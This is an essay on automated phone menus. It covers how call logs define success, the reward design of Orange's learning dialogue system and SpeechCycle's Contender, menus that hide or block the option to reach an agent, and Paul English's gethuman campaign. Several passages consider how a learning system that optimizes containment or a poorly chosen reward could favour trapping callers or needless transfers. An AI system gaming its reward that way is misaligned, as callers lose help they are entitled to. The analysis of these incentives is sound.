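### How a log can tell that a call succeeded

The reward is accurate only if the log correctly records which calls were automated. Neither the 2012 paper nor the patent explains how calls were classified. Presumably the designers marked certain points in the call flow as successes, such as the caller saying that the picture was back.

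SpeechCycle's rule for counting a call as automated was probably stricter than containment. In the test of the invitation prompt that was scored only on automation, the automation rates were about 21% and 22%. They would very likely have been higher if every caller who hung up had counted as automated.

A stricter rule can still count a failed call as a success. *How am I Doing?* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2010) describes a caller who couldn't send e-mail. The system walked him through sending a message to himself and treated the problem as fixed. When it asked whether he needed anything else, he said yes and described the same problem. The system took him through the same steps again, until he asked for an agent. If he had hung up after the first round, the system could easily have logged the call as a success.

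In the same chapter, they call it misguided to assume that call-log statistics can measure performance effectively, or that a single number can express it. Contender, which they introduced the same year, relied on both assumptions because nobody can listen to hundreds of thousands of calls. According to the patent, the company hosting the system may also charge its client a fee for each call that the log reports as successfully completed, which gives the host a reason to prefer a rule that counts more calls as completed.

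### Orange's repair line

Orange's 1013+ service took calls about broken landlines in France. It asked callers why they were calling, tested the line, and, if it found a fault, tried to book a technician's visit. If the caller and the system couldn't agree on a time, the call went to an agent. In October 2009, Orange added a program that learned from each call how to handle the booking. *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation* (Putois, Laroche and Bretier, 2010) describes 1013+ as the first commercial spoken dialogue system to learn while in service.

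The designers let the program choose whether to propose a time or ask the caller to suggest one, whether to speak as "I", as "we" or impersonally, and how to vary the wording or intonation of a sentence. At first it chose at random. After each call, it updated its estimate of the reward that each choice led to, and it came to favor the choices with the highest estimates. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behavior to collect more of a numerical reward.

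A call involves several choices, so a good early choice can look bad because a poor one followed it. Orange's researchers dealt with this in a smaller trial (Laroche and Putois, 2010, *Optimising a handcrafted dialogue system design*). When the program estimated the value of a choice, it gave less weight to calls in which the later choices fell short of the best ones it had identified.

Putois and Laroche (2010), in *Online Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, give the rewards for 1013+:

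- 30 points if the caller got an appointment
- 10 points if the system failed to book one but transferred the caller to an agent
- nothing if the caller hung up
- minus 1 point each time the system failed to hear or understand the caller

When the program chose at random, 51% of calls ended in an appointment and about 36% in a transfer. After it had learned, 70% ended in an appointment and about 20% in a transfer. Assuming the remaining calls were all hang-ups, those fell from 13% to 10%. The program had settled on the impersonal style and on proposing times. When the system asked callers to suggest a time, they hesitated or talked it over with someone in the room, and the speech recognizer did worse.

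The improvement is measured against random choices, which included the worst options, so a good designer might have achieved part of it by hand. But the explanation is plausible, and Orange saw a similar pattern of learning again after it added new servers on day 20. The average score dropped that day because the new servers had to learn from scratch, and in the second month they arrived at the same choices as the old ones.

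Orange could also recognize success more easily than SpeechCycle could. An appointment requires the caller's agreement, so the "yes" that the system logs is part of the task itself, though it doesn't prove that the technician came or fixed the line. Most other calls have no such moment. Orange's *From research to industry*, a later account of the work, raises the familiar problem that a hang-up can mean either success or failure. It describes 1013 as one of very few commercial successes for reinforcement learning in dialogue systems, and gives the difficulty of choosing a reward as one of two main reasons there are so few.

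### What each objective favors

The table below uses Orange's figures to compare its reward with containment on the same calls. The last column is a hypothetical design that books no more appointments than random choices did but makes agents very hard to reach. The rewards leave out the penalties for recognition failures.

| | Random choices | After learning | Agents hard to reach (hypothetical) |
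|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment booked | 51% | 70% | 51% |
| Transferred | 36% | 20% | 6% |
| Hung up | 13% | 10% | 43% |
| Containment rate | 64% | 80% | 94% |
| Strict automation rate | 51% | 70% | 51% |
| Orange's reward per call | 18.9 | 23.0 | 15.9 |

Containment and Orange's reward both rose as the program learned, so a manager could have used either measure on the real data. But the hypothetical design has the best containment rate of the three and the worst reward. It ties with random choices on a strict automation rate, like the one SpeechCycle aimed for. Contender's reward for those two would therefore differ only by call length, and the hypothetical design would score higher if frustrated callers hung up quickly.

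The same comparison works for a single group of callers who are on their way to an agent. Suppose that if the company kept them in the automated system instead, a share q would finish there and the rest would hang up. Under Orange's reward, each caller is worth 10 points if transferred and an average of 30q points if kept. Keeping them earns more points only if q is more than one third.

Orange's researchers had used harsher scoring in the smaller trial, where 40 test subjects called a system that helped them install an internet box. The system earned 10 points for a successful installation and 5 for pointing the caller to another way of getting it done, and it lost 10 for a hang-up or failed installation. If a transfer had also earned 5 points, keeping callers in the system would have scored higher on average than transferring them only if more than three quarters of them completed the installation.

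| Objective | Finished | Transferred | Hung up | Keeping callers pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 1 | 0 | 1 | always |
| Strict automation rate | 1 | 0 | 0 | anyone finishes |
| Orange's 1013+ reward | 30 | 10 | 0 | more than 1 in 3 finish |
| Orange's trial prices | 10 | 5 | −10 | more than 3 in 4 finish |

Scoring a hang-up lower than a transfer therefore limits how many callers the company may lose for each one it keeps from reaching an agent. On 1013+ the limit was two lost callers for each extra appointment, which still seems generous. The company can change this limit by adjusting the scores, and it needs no new data because the log already separates transfers from hang-ups.

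Automatic tuning needs a reliable sign that a call succeeded. On a package-tracking line, many callers hear the delivery date and hang up satisfied. If those calls earned no reward, the program would score higher by transferring callers to an agent after they already had their answer.

Nothing published about either system shows that it learned to trap callers. On Orange's line, hang-ups seem to have fallen along with transfers, which suggests that the system did not. SpeechCycle published the rewards from its tests but not the hang-up rates, so its results don't show whether its system did. Both systems could choose only among versions that designers had written.

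Some settings that designers adjust affect how easily a caller reaches an agent. One example in the Contender patent is how readily the speech recognizer accepts the word "operator", which designers may reduce because the recognizer can mistake background noise for the word. There is no sign that SpeechCycle ever let a Contender tune this setting. If it had, a missed request for an agent would have lowered the reward only by making the call longer.

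## Designs that make an agent hard to reach, and why companies keep them

Designers can raise containment with much blunter changes than adjusting how readily a speech recognizer accepts the word "operator". They can leave the agent option out of the menu, make the system treat pressing zero as an error, or have it end the call after too many errors. Most of these designs have some legitimate use, but nearly all raise the rate because a caller who gives up while looking for an agent counts as contained.

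### The shortcuts of 2005 and 2006

Much of the evidence about individual companies' phone systems comes from people trying to get around them. Paul English, a travel entrepreneur in Boston, collected the key presses and phrases that got callers through to a person, and his campaign made the news in late 2005. Institutional Investor reprinted his 2006 list, which has about 260 entries.

| Company | How to reach a person, according to English's list |
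|---|---|
| Charter Communications | press 0 eight times |
| E-Z Pass | press 0 four times, ignoring the "invalid response" messages |
| Travelocity | press # ten times, ignoring the messages about not understanding |
| Qwest | say "agent" five times |
| Kohl's credit card | give account information, then press 0 three times |
| Bank of America | press *0, on any of the bank's numbers |
| Sovereign Bank | say nothing and press nothing |
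| L.L. Bean | no shortcut needed |

The list doesn't show how common these designs were. English worked out most of the shortcuts by trial and error and got others from callers and customer service employees, according to CBS News' *Customer Service Secret Revealed*. The editors at Institutional Investor did not vouch for the entries. Many of the companies were easy to reach. About 20 of the numbers went straight to a person, and at about 40 more, callers only had to press zero once.

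In November 2005, reporters tried such shortcuts at about 60 companies and government agencies for The Seattle Times' *How to outsmart automated phone systems*, and spent more than two and a half hours on hold. United Airlines was the slowest. Even with the shortcuts, it took 16½ minutes from the start of the call to reach a person. Starbucks' card service took 16 minutes. At Southwest Airlines, a person picked up in 20 seconds. Nordstrom had no automated system, and someone answered before the reporters heard a ring.

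These times include waiting in the agents' queue, so they depend on staffing as well as on menus. United's 16½ minutes may have been mostly time on hold, and the reporters may have called at a busy hour. The test is better evidence of what happened inside the menus, where the reporters ran into loops, disconnections and messages falsely saying the system had not understood them.

### An agent option that callers don't hear

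Early phone menus ended with an offer to press zero for an operator. Eric Soderstrom, a designer at the customer-service company ttec, says in Speech Technology's *With Voice Design, Putting Callers First Is Always a Best Practice* that callers who weren't sure which option they needed chose the last one they had heard, usually the agent. At one financial services firm, more than 40% of callers did so. ttec now lets callers transfer to an agent if they ask, but doesn't tell them that they can.

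Some automated phone systems read callers a list of tasks without mentioning that they can ask for a person. Callers who think to say "agent" get through. Others try one of the tasks, and some of them get what they need, which is the legitimate reason for the design. The rest hang up. The log records which prompts the system played and when the caller left, but not that the caller was waiting for an option to speak to a person.

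Companies can also wait until a later menu to offer an agent. In 2014, the consulting firm Software Advice examined the phone systems of 50 Fortune 500 companies. According to Klie's *The Hidden Sources of Poor Customer Service* (2015), fewer than a quarter offered an agent in the top menu, and most made callers wait until the third. Summaries of the study differ, however. Cyara's *Is Your IVR Driving Away Potential Customers?* (2015) reports that only 28% offered an agent by the third menu.

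Cyara, which sells testing tools for phone systems, recommends offering an agent by the third menu because this "keeps opt out volume low" while still giving callers a way to reach one. Ameyo's *8 IVR Software Optimization Techniques of Fortune 500 Companies* says that making the option hard to find lowers operating costs but may lead more callers to hang up. Both claims are plausible, but neither company gives figures to support them.

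A 2007 study by Wilkie and colleagues, summarized in *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), is the nearest thing to an experiment on these designs. It compared a phone-banking system that read out its menu options with one that left some unspoken to encourage callers to ask for what they wanted. Hiding the options may have kept people from completing their banking tasks. The study did not test the option of speaking to an agent, but callers also have to guess that this option exists when the menu leaves it out.

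Dean's questionnaire study, *What's wrong with IVR self‐service* (2008), found that people strongly preferred a human operator and were bothered when they couldn't choose one at the start. But their satisfaction depended mainly on how quickly the transaction went. Not announcing the option to reach an agent may therefore annoy few callers on a line that reads out bank balances in 30 seconds, but many more on a line for disputed bills.

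A company can also raise containment without hiding the option to reach an agent. The North American financial institution that saved about $100 million a year with its IVR later redesigned the system around what callers needed. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* reports that containment rose by 2 to 5 percent, and that satisfaction rose by 10 to 25 percent for the types of call the redesign covered. A single unnamed company is weak evidence of what a typical redesign achieves.

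A trial could directly measure the effect of hiding the option to speak to an agent. The company would announce the option to a random half of callers and later ask people in both halves whether they had solved their problem. Companies that already test prompts on live calls could do this easily, but published results from such trials are hard to find.

Design guides differ on how prominent the option to reach a person should be. Speech Technology's *10 Best Practices for Making the IVR a Desirable Destination* puts a live-agent option first on its list. Speech Technology's *Companies Learn Slowly from IVR Mistakes* recommends letting callers reach a person at any time by pressing a button, because a lost or frustrated caller might otherwise hang up and never call again. Google Cloud's current guide to designing AI voice agents defines the goal as helping people finish a task without escalating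 to a human. But it also recommends tracking misrouted callers and first-call resolution, which would reveal some of the harm if a designer pursued that goal by blocking transfers.

### Zero treated as a wrong answer

Some systems treat a zero as an invalid entry. According to Mail & Guardian's *Tired of talking to a machine?* (2005), Ikea callers who pressed zero once, or several times too slowly, heard the menu again. Pressing it many times in quick succession got them through.

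Pressing zero repeatedly works because many systems connect the caller to a person after a few invalid entries. Callers who know this keep pressing, while those who believe the error message go back to the menu or hang up. Repetition also works with speech, and in his list English advised Delta's callers to say "agent" three or four times. If one in ten callers gave up after each refusal, a system that transfers people only when they ask for the fifth time, as Qwest's reportedly did, would lose about a third of those who wanted an agent.

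With a log of every key press, like the one in the patent *Apparatus and method for logging events*, a company could count the contained calls in which the caller had pressed zero to reach an agent. The containment rate doesn't include these key presses.

Companies have a legitimate reason to disable the zero key. If it connects callers to the main desk, employees there get swamped with questions they can't answer, as The Seattle Times explains. Callers who go through the menu are more likely to reach someone who can help. Still, the two call-center consultants the newspaper interviewed, Howard Lee and Paul Kowal, urged their clients to connect callers who press zero.

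Disabling zero can also shorten the queue, but it doesn't necessarily help more callers. Suppose 30 out of 100 callers want an agent and the company has enough staff to answer 20. If zero works, 30 people join the queue and 10 give up on hold. If the company disables zero and 10 people give up in the menu instead, the other 20 all get an answer, and sooner. Agents help 20 people either way, but containment rises from 70% to 80% if the company counts a transfer when a caller joins the queue. The change also shifts the advantage from patient callers to stubborn ones and those who have read English's list.

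### Questions before a transfer

A system may recognize a request for an agent and still not grant it. In a recording in EcomCrew's *Nightmare with AT&T*, a business owner says "representative" and the system asks why he called. He answers that AT&T hasn't responded to an open case, and the system asks whether this is about his mobile phone. English's list had Virgin Mobile callers press 2 and then say a series of phrases. The fourth was "live advisor", and more questions followed.

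One such question is often worthwhile. An agent who handles mobile phones may be unable to fix a broadband fault, and a caller who reaches the wrong department has to wait again. Each further question is harder to justify, especially if the answer doesn't change where the call goes. A company could check this by comparing the answers in its logs with the queues callers ended up in. If a caller hangs up halfway through the questions, the log shows a request for an agent followed by a disconnection, and the call counts as contained.

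Many systems also ask callers to identify themselves before offering anything else. SBC wanted a phone number first, and Fidelity asked for a Social Security number. Callers without the number at hand may conclude that they can't go on, but often the number wasn't required. English's list advised pressing # three times at Fidelity and telling Wells Fargo's system "I don't know" when it asked for the account number. If a caller didn't know this and went to look for a bank statement, the log would record a silence or an invalid entry, followed by a hang-up.

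There are better reasons for asking callers to identify themselves than for most designs that slow them down. Soderstrom writes that designers used to require a log-in only when a transaction needed it, but customers are now used to logging in first. The system can then leave out irrelevant options, or ask a caller with a repair appointment whether they are calling about that. According to O'Reilly's extract from a book on voice-interface design, the system can also collect details such as a credit card number before an agent answers.

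This also saves money even if every call still reaches an agent. *Companies Learn Slowly from IVR Mistakes* gives the example of a company that cuts 30 seconds from each of a million calls a year. That saves about 8,300 hours of agents' time, or roughly $400,000 at what the Postal Service paid its agents. Such savings could justify asking for an account number, but the system can achieve them without turning away callers who don't have one.

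### Loops and disconnections

In a looping menu, every choice eventually leads back to the start. The Seattle Times found systems that "trapped callers in an endless loop of options". Repeating a menu once helps callers who missed it or got distracted. An endless loop doesn't help them, though it can arise by accident if two designers each send their unmatched calls to the other's menu. In the log, the same prompts repeat until the caller hangs up. Each of these hang-ups raises containment, but the calls also get longer, so a company that tracks time in the system as well would have a warning sign.

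Some systems hang up on the caller. English warned that pressing zero repeatedly could cause this, and the Seattle reporters were hung up on. Software Advice's survey led to the same warning nine years later. Ameyo describes systems that treat repeated zeros as a failure to give an expected response and disconnect the caller.

A phone system needs a way to end calls when nobody is there, such as accidental pocket calls, but a person who presses zero five times is clearly still on the line. Hanging up on that person raises containment, even though such disconnections are easy to count if the log records who ended the call. Ameyo and Cyara both concede that hanging up on callers can reduce call volume, but advise against it because those callers may take their business elsewhere.

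### Callers sent elsewhere

A company can also make its phone number hard to find. English's first tip was to get the correct number from directory assistance or a web search, and his last was to try the investor-relations department or the president's office. The Seattle reporters recommended checking a warranty card or a receipt. This advice suggests that some companies didn't display their numbers prominently, but it doesn't show that any had removed a number from their website.

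When a company removes its phone number from its website, the calls this prevents don't appear in the call log. The effect on containment depends on who stops calling. If 30 of 100 calls are transferred to an agent, the containment rate is 70%. The rate falls to 67% if 10 people with easy questions find the answer online instead of calling, but rises to 78% if 10 people who needed an agent give up looking for the number. The legitimate reason for removing the number is to get people with simple questions to use the website, so a company that succeeds at this may see its containment rate fall.

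Other callers reach the phone system, but it sends them to the website. In *Psych! Don't Send Callers to a Web Site*, published in Speech Technology, voice-interface designer Susan Hura calls this her number one complaint. The caller listens to the menu, chooses an option such as order status, answers the questions, and then hears that order status is available online. Hura heard one caller burst out that they couldn't go online because they didn't have their computer.

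Such a call counts as contained and deflected, and perhaps as completed if the message about the website is the last prompt in that part of the call flow.

The companies Hura dealt with usually argued that it would cost too much to offer everything by phone, or that some tasks don't suit speech. The second is sometimes true, since nobody wants to hear a ten-page form read aloud. Hura suggests reading a short summary, offering to e-mail or fax the form, and always offering an agent if the system can't help.

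### A model of profitable hassle

Companies save on agents' wages when callers give up, and they may also save on refunds. Dukes and Zhu (2019) model this second saving in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, where a company's first-level agents can offer only limited compensation. Customers who want more have to escalate their complaint to a manager, which takes time and annoys them. Dukes and Zhu call this a hassle cost. After each offer, the customer decides whether to accept it or keep pushing for a better one, much like a shopper deciding whether to try another store.

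In a simplified example, a company owes five customers refunds of $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100. First-level agents can't give refunds, and reaching a manager takes each customer the equivalent of $50 in time and frustration. The two customers owed less than $50 give up, which saves the company $60. The other three get their refunds but go through $150 worth of hassle between them, so customers lose much more than the company saves.

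Hassle can also screen out false claims. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article for general readers about this research, gives the example of a store that makes customers bring in a laptop to prove that it is defective. The trip may take an honest customer an afternoon, but it deters people who have no defective laptop to show. In an early version of the model, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, Dukes (2016) looked for the structure that minimizes payouts on the condition that the company honors legitimate complaints. A company can formally meet that condition even if many people with legitimate complaints never reach a manager.

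The main result is that a company can make more profit with tiers than without them. The model also has implications for prices and for who gets refunds:

- If customers are unlikely to escalate, the company can restrict its first-level agents further, raise prices or lower quality, according to Zhu in a summary by the University of Minnesota.
- If the company depends on customers staying for years, it uses fewer tiers and probably charges more to make up for the extra refunds.
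- Groups with higher hassle costs get less compensation on average. Dukes and Zhu cite studies and surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may be among them.

The evidence that real companies behave this way is less developed. Dukes and Zhu studied incentives in customer service at more than a dozen companies and interviewed call-center managers. An Indian call center for a seller of language-learning products did not let its first-level agents give refunds. Customers who insisted had to call the US headquarters during business hours. But Zhu told the Star Tribune, in *"Your call is important to us"*, that the study relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not independently measure customer service across industries. The study shows that tiers can be profitable and that some companies have them, but not how much those companies save.

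The model is also about human agents and compensation, not automated menus. An IVR can work like an extra bottom tier that can't give refunds, but a caller asking where a parcel is isn't claiming money, so the company saves only the agent's time on that call.

English's list advises callers to ask for the sales department, which "always seem to answer quickly". A company that used hassle to discourage claims would make buying easier than complaining, but a company that had never thought about refunds would also answer its sales line first, because those calls bring in money. L.L. Bean, Blair and Cabela's, three of the companies where a person answered directly, were catalog retailers that took orders by phone, so a caller who gave up could be a lost sale.

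Dukes and Zhu expect the problem to be worse where customers have few alternatives. In a commentary, they argue that this explains the complaints about airlines, cable companies and internet providers. Kowal, the consultant in the Seattle Times report, blamed competition instead. He thought that customers who compared prices online had cut companies' margins so much that the companies could no longer afford to spend much time on service. These views are compatible if competition improves only what customers consider when they choose. Someone comparing two airfares sees the prices but not how long it takes to reach an agent.

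### Budgets and contracts

The wage savings are easier to put in a budget. CCW Digital's *The Business Case for IVRs and Automated Speech Recognition* tells managers how to justify buying a phone system. It puts the cost of a call at $3 to $7 if the caller presses zero for an agent, and at 45 cents if the system handles it. It says that cutting these opt-outs by 5% saves US companies with more than 100 agents an average of over $500,000 a year. The figures come from a 2005 trade journal and may well be optimistic.

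At those prices, $500,000 corresponds to about 76,000 to 196,000 fewer calls a year reaching an agent. The article assumes that the system contains and resolves these calls, and it recommends investing in a design that is easy to use. But a manager who has promised the savings can also deliver them by making it harder for callers to reach an agent by pressing zero.

Many companies don't track anything that would reveal the problem. McKinsey writes that most IVR systems are designed only to reduce calls to agents, and that many organizations track only containment, not satisfaction. It also says that many systems fail to cut costs, perhaps because customers call again.

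There is less public evidence about vendor contracts. A fee for each completed call, as in SpeechCycle's patent, can work well if "completed" means the caller got what they wanted. Under a looser definition, the vendor is also paid when callers give up. Some sellers of AI agents now use similar pricing. A vendor that charges by the minute earns more from a menu that loops than from one that quickly transfers the caller.

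### What a lost customer costs

Surveys suggest that bad phone systems drive many customers away. Vonage (2019) reported that 51% of consumers had abandoned a business because they reached an automated menu, and that this cost businesses $262 per customer per year. Cyara cites a Purdue University study in which 63% of customers said they would take their business elsewhere after a bad experience with an IVR. Vonage and Cyara both sell products for companies worried about this, and people who say they would leave don't always do so. Dean's more modest finding, that frustration with the phone system lowered people's regard for the company as a whole, is easier to believe.

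Even a few lost customers could wipe out the savings from hiding the agent option. If an avoided transfer saves $4 and a lost customer costs $262, hiding the option saves money only if it drives away fewer than one customer for every 65 transfers it avoids. But Vonage's $262 is probably lost revenue. If a tenth of that is profit, the company breaks even over the year at about one lost customer for every six or seven avoided transfers.

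A company may therefore judge, correctly, that annoying its customers will do it little harm. *Why is customer service so bad?* notes that United remained very profitable, with no noticeable loss of market share, after a video showed a passenger being dragged off a plane in 2017. Amas Tenumah, who spent two decades in the call-center industry, says much the same about an airline that customers hate but return to whenever the price is right. His remark appears in 99% Invisible's *Your Call Is Important to Us*, a podcast interview with the reporter Chris Colin. Colin adds that chief executives now stay for shorter periods and care more about immediate savings. The savings also appear in the call center's budget at once, while the loss of a customer appears in the sales figures months later, when few people would connect it to the phone menu.

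### Deliberate designs and designs the numbers favored

Some companies clearly intended to make agents hard to reach. The most direct evidence comes from Soderstrom, who had designed speech systems for 20 years. He writes that designers at one point tried to increase containment by removing the zero option from menus and making systems stop recognizing "operator" and its synonyms. Callers ended up in what he calls "IVR purgatory". Complaints and satisfaction surveys forced the designers to reconsider, and they took years to find a balance. Soderstrom doesn't name the companies or say how much the rate rose, but his account is more credible because he is describing his own profession's mistake.

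Other insiders make broader claims. Dukes and Zhu wrote in Harvard Business Review that some companies make the process difficult for callers in the hope that they will give up. Tenumah told Fortune (2024) that customer service is "designed to inject friction" for the sake of profit. Neither statement is about a specific design at a specific company.

English's list offers some indirect evidence. Pressing *0 worked on all of Bank of America's numbers, so someone had probably programmed it as a route to an agent, but callers needed a list to learn about it. That shows a decision not to publicize the route, possibly for the same reason as ttec's. Where pressing zero eight times leads to an agent, the evidence is weaker, because the system may just be following its usual rule for callers it can't understand.

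A company can also end up with such a design without anyone wanting callers to fail. Colin doubts that executives ever ask for bad service. He thinks they ask for certain numbers, and the people below them find ways to deliver those numbers. His example is the average handling time of human agents. Tenumah told him that agents who fear a penalty for long calls sometimes hang up on customers to lower their average. Those hang-ups come after the transfer, so they don't affect containment. But a designer with a containment target is under similar pressure, and can meet the target by keeping whichever menu sends the fewest calls to agents.

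To prove that this happened, a company would have to publish the versions it tried, the containment rate for each, and what happened to the callers. The tests SpeechCycle and Orange published don't show this. In the case Soderstrom describes, the designers deliberately blocked transfers to raise the containment rate.

Some bad designs probably result from neglect. McKinsey describes menus written in a company's internal jargon and systems that nobody updates when the products change. If nobody has assigned a function to a key, pressing it may produce an error message by default. In 2005, Macy's customers had to press zero repeatedly while a recorded voice told them it couldn't understand. A spokeswoman told The Seattle Times that this "obviously isn't what we want our customers doing", and said that within a month the first menu would tell callers how to reach a person. A company that tracks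 only containment could take much longer to notice such a fault, because the fault makes its figures look better.

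## How callers fought back

Macy's changed its phone menu after the 2005 story, but not in the way its spokeswoman had promised. When reporters called again in November 2006 for The Seattle Times' *Navigating the automated-phone-system maze*, they had to press 3 and then say "customer service" five or six times while the system kept asking for a Social Security number. Ten of the companies they tried had made it harder to reach a person since the year before. By then many callers were looking up ways around the menus.

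### The Cheat Sheet

Paul English began his list of shortcuts while he was chief technology officer of Kayak, a travel search site he had co-founded, and he has given several reasons for starting it. The Seattle Times reported that he called his phone company with a simple question about call forwarding and went through four departments, which gave him contradictory answers. In *GetHuman Founding Story*, English (2022) writes that his father, who had early-stage Alzheimer's disease, took the recorded voice for a person and couldn't see why it didn't understand him.

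In March 2005, by his own recollection that year, he posted shortcuts for about ten companies on his blog and called the list the IVR Cheat Sheet. Readers sent in more, as did call-center employees, who told him they hated getting callers who were already angry. By November 6, when the Boston Globe wrote about it, the list covered 108 companies.

The article made English famous. A second Globe story on December 2, which a reader pasted into the comments on Loose Wire Blog, reported that the list was getting more than 80,000 visits a day and that English had given over 100 interviews. *Under New Management*, a New York Times column by Taylor (2006), reported that more than a million people visited English's blog in January 2006. In February English launched gethuman.com, a volunteer campaign with shortcuts for nearly 400 companies.

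NPR tested the list during an interview with English, transcribed in Texas Public Radio's *Phone Guide Is a Real Customer Service*. The host, Steve Inskeep, called Apple, pressed zero repeatedly, and then had to say "operator" four times. Two NPR employees tried 15 other shortcuts and reached a person in 56 seconds on average. They don't seem to have called the same companies without the shortcuts, so the test doesn't show how much time the list saved. The average also depends on which companies they picked, since the Seattle reporters waited 16 minutes at two companies that same month, even with the shortcuts.

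For *Time to Human, Cell Phone Companies Day 3* (2006), the blog Consumerist used the list's shortcuts to skip the menus at every mobile carrier and time how fast the staff picked up. T-Mobile's staff answered in two seconds.

The list itself probably had little effect on any company's containment rate. Sovereign Bank told the Globe that 25 million people called it each year and that 85% of them never talked to a human. If a million visitors a month had spread evenly over 400 companies and made one call each, every company would have received 2,500 of those calls a month, or about one in 800 of Sovereign's monthly calls.

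The ordinary habit of pressing zero mattered far more. Richard Shapiro, who ran a customer-retention firm, estimated for the Globe that 40% of people calling a toll-free number pressed it immediately. Companies were already resisting the habit before the Cheat Sheet appeared. An earlier New York Times article, *Customer Service*, describes systems that ignored the first one, two or three presses.

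### Ten standards and a set of grades

In August 2006 English gave the opening keynote at SpeechTEK, the speech industry's main conference. According to Opus Research's *SpeechTEK 2006 in Plain English* (2006), the departing conference chair got e-mails telling him to "stop consorting with the enemy". English used the speech to propose standards for telephone service. Microsoft (2006) announced that it and Nuance, a maker of speech recognition software, would work with him to promote them. English's team planned to publish a final version after 60 days of public comment. Companies could then register compliant phone lines and play an "earcon", a short sound telling callers that the line met the standards.

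A phone-system administrator named Richard copied the ten standards into a trade forum. In shortened form, they are:

1. Callers can always press zero or say "operator" to join the queue for a human.
2. Callers hear an accurate estimate of the wait when they join the queue, and updates later.
3. Nobody has to repeat information they have already given.
4. If no human is available, the company offers to call back.
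5. Speech systems also accept key presses.
6. Callers don't have to sit through long prompts.
7. Callers can interrupt a prompt.
8. The system never disconnects a caller for making errors or staying silent.
9. The system starts in the language most of its callers speak and lets them change it.
10. Agents speak clearly.

There were also optional "gold standards", such as letting callers turn off the hold music. Richard thought his own system met everything on the main list except the wait estimate and perhaps the last item, since it was hard to find anyone in Mississippi without an accent. An installer on the forum objected that without music, callers think the line has gone dead and complain of ten-minute waits that lasted 30 seconds.

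Two of the standards would have lowered containment at many companies. A working zero key lets some callers transfer instead of hanging up, and a ban on disconnections does the same for callers the system would have cut off. But none of the ten standards required a company to count the callers who gave up, so a manager could have adopted them all and still judged the system by its containment rate.

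Many designers agreed with English about the rate. James Larson, a consultant, wrote in Speech Technology's *Policies and Technologies for Improving the Customer Experience* that many companies had a policy of containment, which interface designers had long known was bad. Walter Rolandi, another consultant, pointed out in Speech Technology's *The gethuman Factor* that several of English's proposals had been accepted practice for years. He blamed companies that cared more about savings than about whether callers could use the system.

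The VUI Post (2007), a blog by a designer at the phone-system company Angel.com, turned the same point into a complaint. English was presenting familiar advice as a discovery, the designer wrote, and backing it with loaded survey questions put to whoever happened to visit his website. (The blog also noted that Rolandi belonged to the gethuman team.)

#### What became of them

English promised ratings several times. In February 2006 he planned a monthly list of the best and worst companies. In April his project manager Lorna Rankin told Graham, a reporter in Virginia, that ratings would appear at the end of that month. In November English announced that three teams of volunteers would audit 500 companies every month against the ten standards.

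Make (2007) reported in July that companies were graded from A to F on users' waiting times, the complexity of the menus, the number of "your call is important to us" messages, and how patronizing the prompts were. Hertz, Hyatt and L.L. Bean were among those with top marks. The grades were still in use that December, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Companies returning to the human touch* (2007) explained that only companies that answered their phones directly got the best ones.

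The standards didn't require that, so a company with a short menu and a working zero key could have met all ten and apparently still missed an A. The grades seem to be based more on visitors' experiences than on the audits English had announced, though some auditing may have contributed.

There is no sign that any company registered a phone line or played the earcon. In Speech Technology's *The User Becomes a Standard Bearer*, which discusses the gethuman campaign, designers still said their industry had no agreed standard, and some doubted it could have one. English's own history of the site doesn't mention the standards or the audits. In 2012 he handed gethuman over to a friend, Christian Allen, who turned it into a business.

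Microsoft and Nuance seem to have contributed little beyond their names. On the day of the keynote, Nuance (2006) offered its own speech application blueprint as a way to reach English's goals. Earlier that year, Nuance (2006) had advertised that its call-routing product would save $4 million a year for a call center taking ten million calls, by reducing misrouted calls and "zero-outs" and raising automation rates. The two positions are compatible if callers press zero less often because the system understands them. But a company that bought the product to save the $4 million would presumably track the number of zero-outs, which it could also reduce by disabling the zero key.

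### The case for staying in the menu

Angel.com was the first company to answer the Cheat Sheet publicly. Its chief executive, Michael Zirngibl, told the Globe in December 2005 that he applauded English's efforts for consumers but that automated systems often helped people more efficiently than agents did. He added that it was easy for English to recommend talking more with customers when Kayak was losing money. Angel.com also bought Google ads that appeared when anyone searched for English's name, which English called "slightly sleazy".

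Loose Wire Blog quotes the company's more serious argument, a list of five reasons not to press zero. One reason was that a caller who skips the menu ends up in the general queue, which is probably the longest, and explains the problem to an agent who can't solve it and transfers the call to another queue.

Whether this is right depends mostly on how long the queues are. Suppose the menu takes 90 seconds and sends 15% of callers to the wrong department, while pressing zero takes 10 seconds and sends half of them to the wrong one, and anyone misdirected has to queue again. If each queue takes two minutes, pressing zero saves the average caller about 40 seconds. If each takes ten minutes, it adds more than two minutes. The two options take equally long when each queue is just under four minutes, so on a busy line Angel.com's advice would have been good for many callers. It wouldn't have helped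 those whose problem didn't fit any of the menu options.

Angel.com also argued that using the system for easy requests leaves agents free for difficult ones. This seems correct, and it is the best argument against pressing zero out of habit. A caller who insists on an agent for a bank balance makes everyone behind them wait longer. The claim that most automated systems are good had weaker support. The blog tentatively traced it to a survey for Nuance in which about 134 respondents had recently used such a system.

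English conceded that automated systems could save time on simple requests and sometimes find the right department. But he wrote that callers weren't stupid and "should be given the choice to connect to a human when they want". He was arguing that callers should decide whether to accept a longer wait or use the menu, which doesn't refute the argument about queues. A caller who hears an honest estimate of the wait can make that decision fairly well. English included such an estimate in his standards, and Angel.com recommended one in the tips for businesses it published in reply. According to TMCnet, Angel.com also told companies not to hide the option of a live agent or make callers repeat themselves. Zirngibl and English disagreed much more about whether callers should bypass existing phone systems than about how to build one.

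In Speech Technology's *Gethuman?*, Ian Jacobs, an analyst at the research firm Frost & Sullivan, raised a more basic objection to the campaign's principle of "humans first", under which an available human should answer quickly and find out what the caller needs. Jacobs thought companies had to keep some agents in reserve for their most valuable customers, because losing those customers would leave less money for serving anyone. The more modest standard about pressing zero only lets callers join a queue, so a company could comply with it and still answer its best customers first.

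Others thought the campaign had the wrong target. Opus Research cited a list of callers' ten biggest frustrations and judged that only two had anything to do with speech technology. Waiting on hold topped the list, and skipping the menu doesn't help with that. English's critics were also right that reaching a person doesn't guarantee an answer.

### How each shortcut changed the data

Callers had other options besides zero, and each one left a misleading trace in the call log.

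| What the caller does | Why it can work | What the log seems to show |
|---|---|---|
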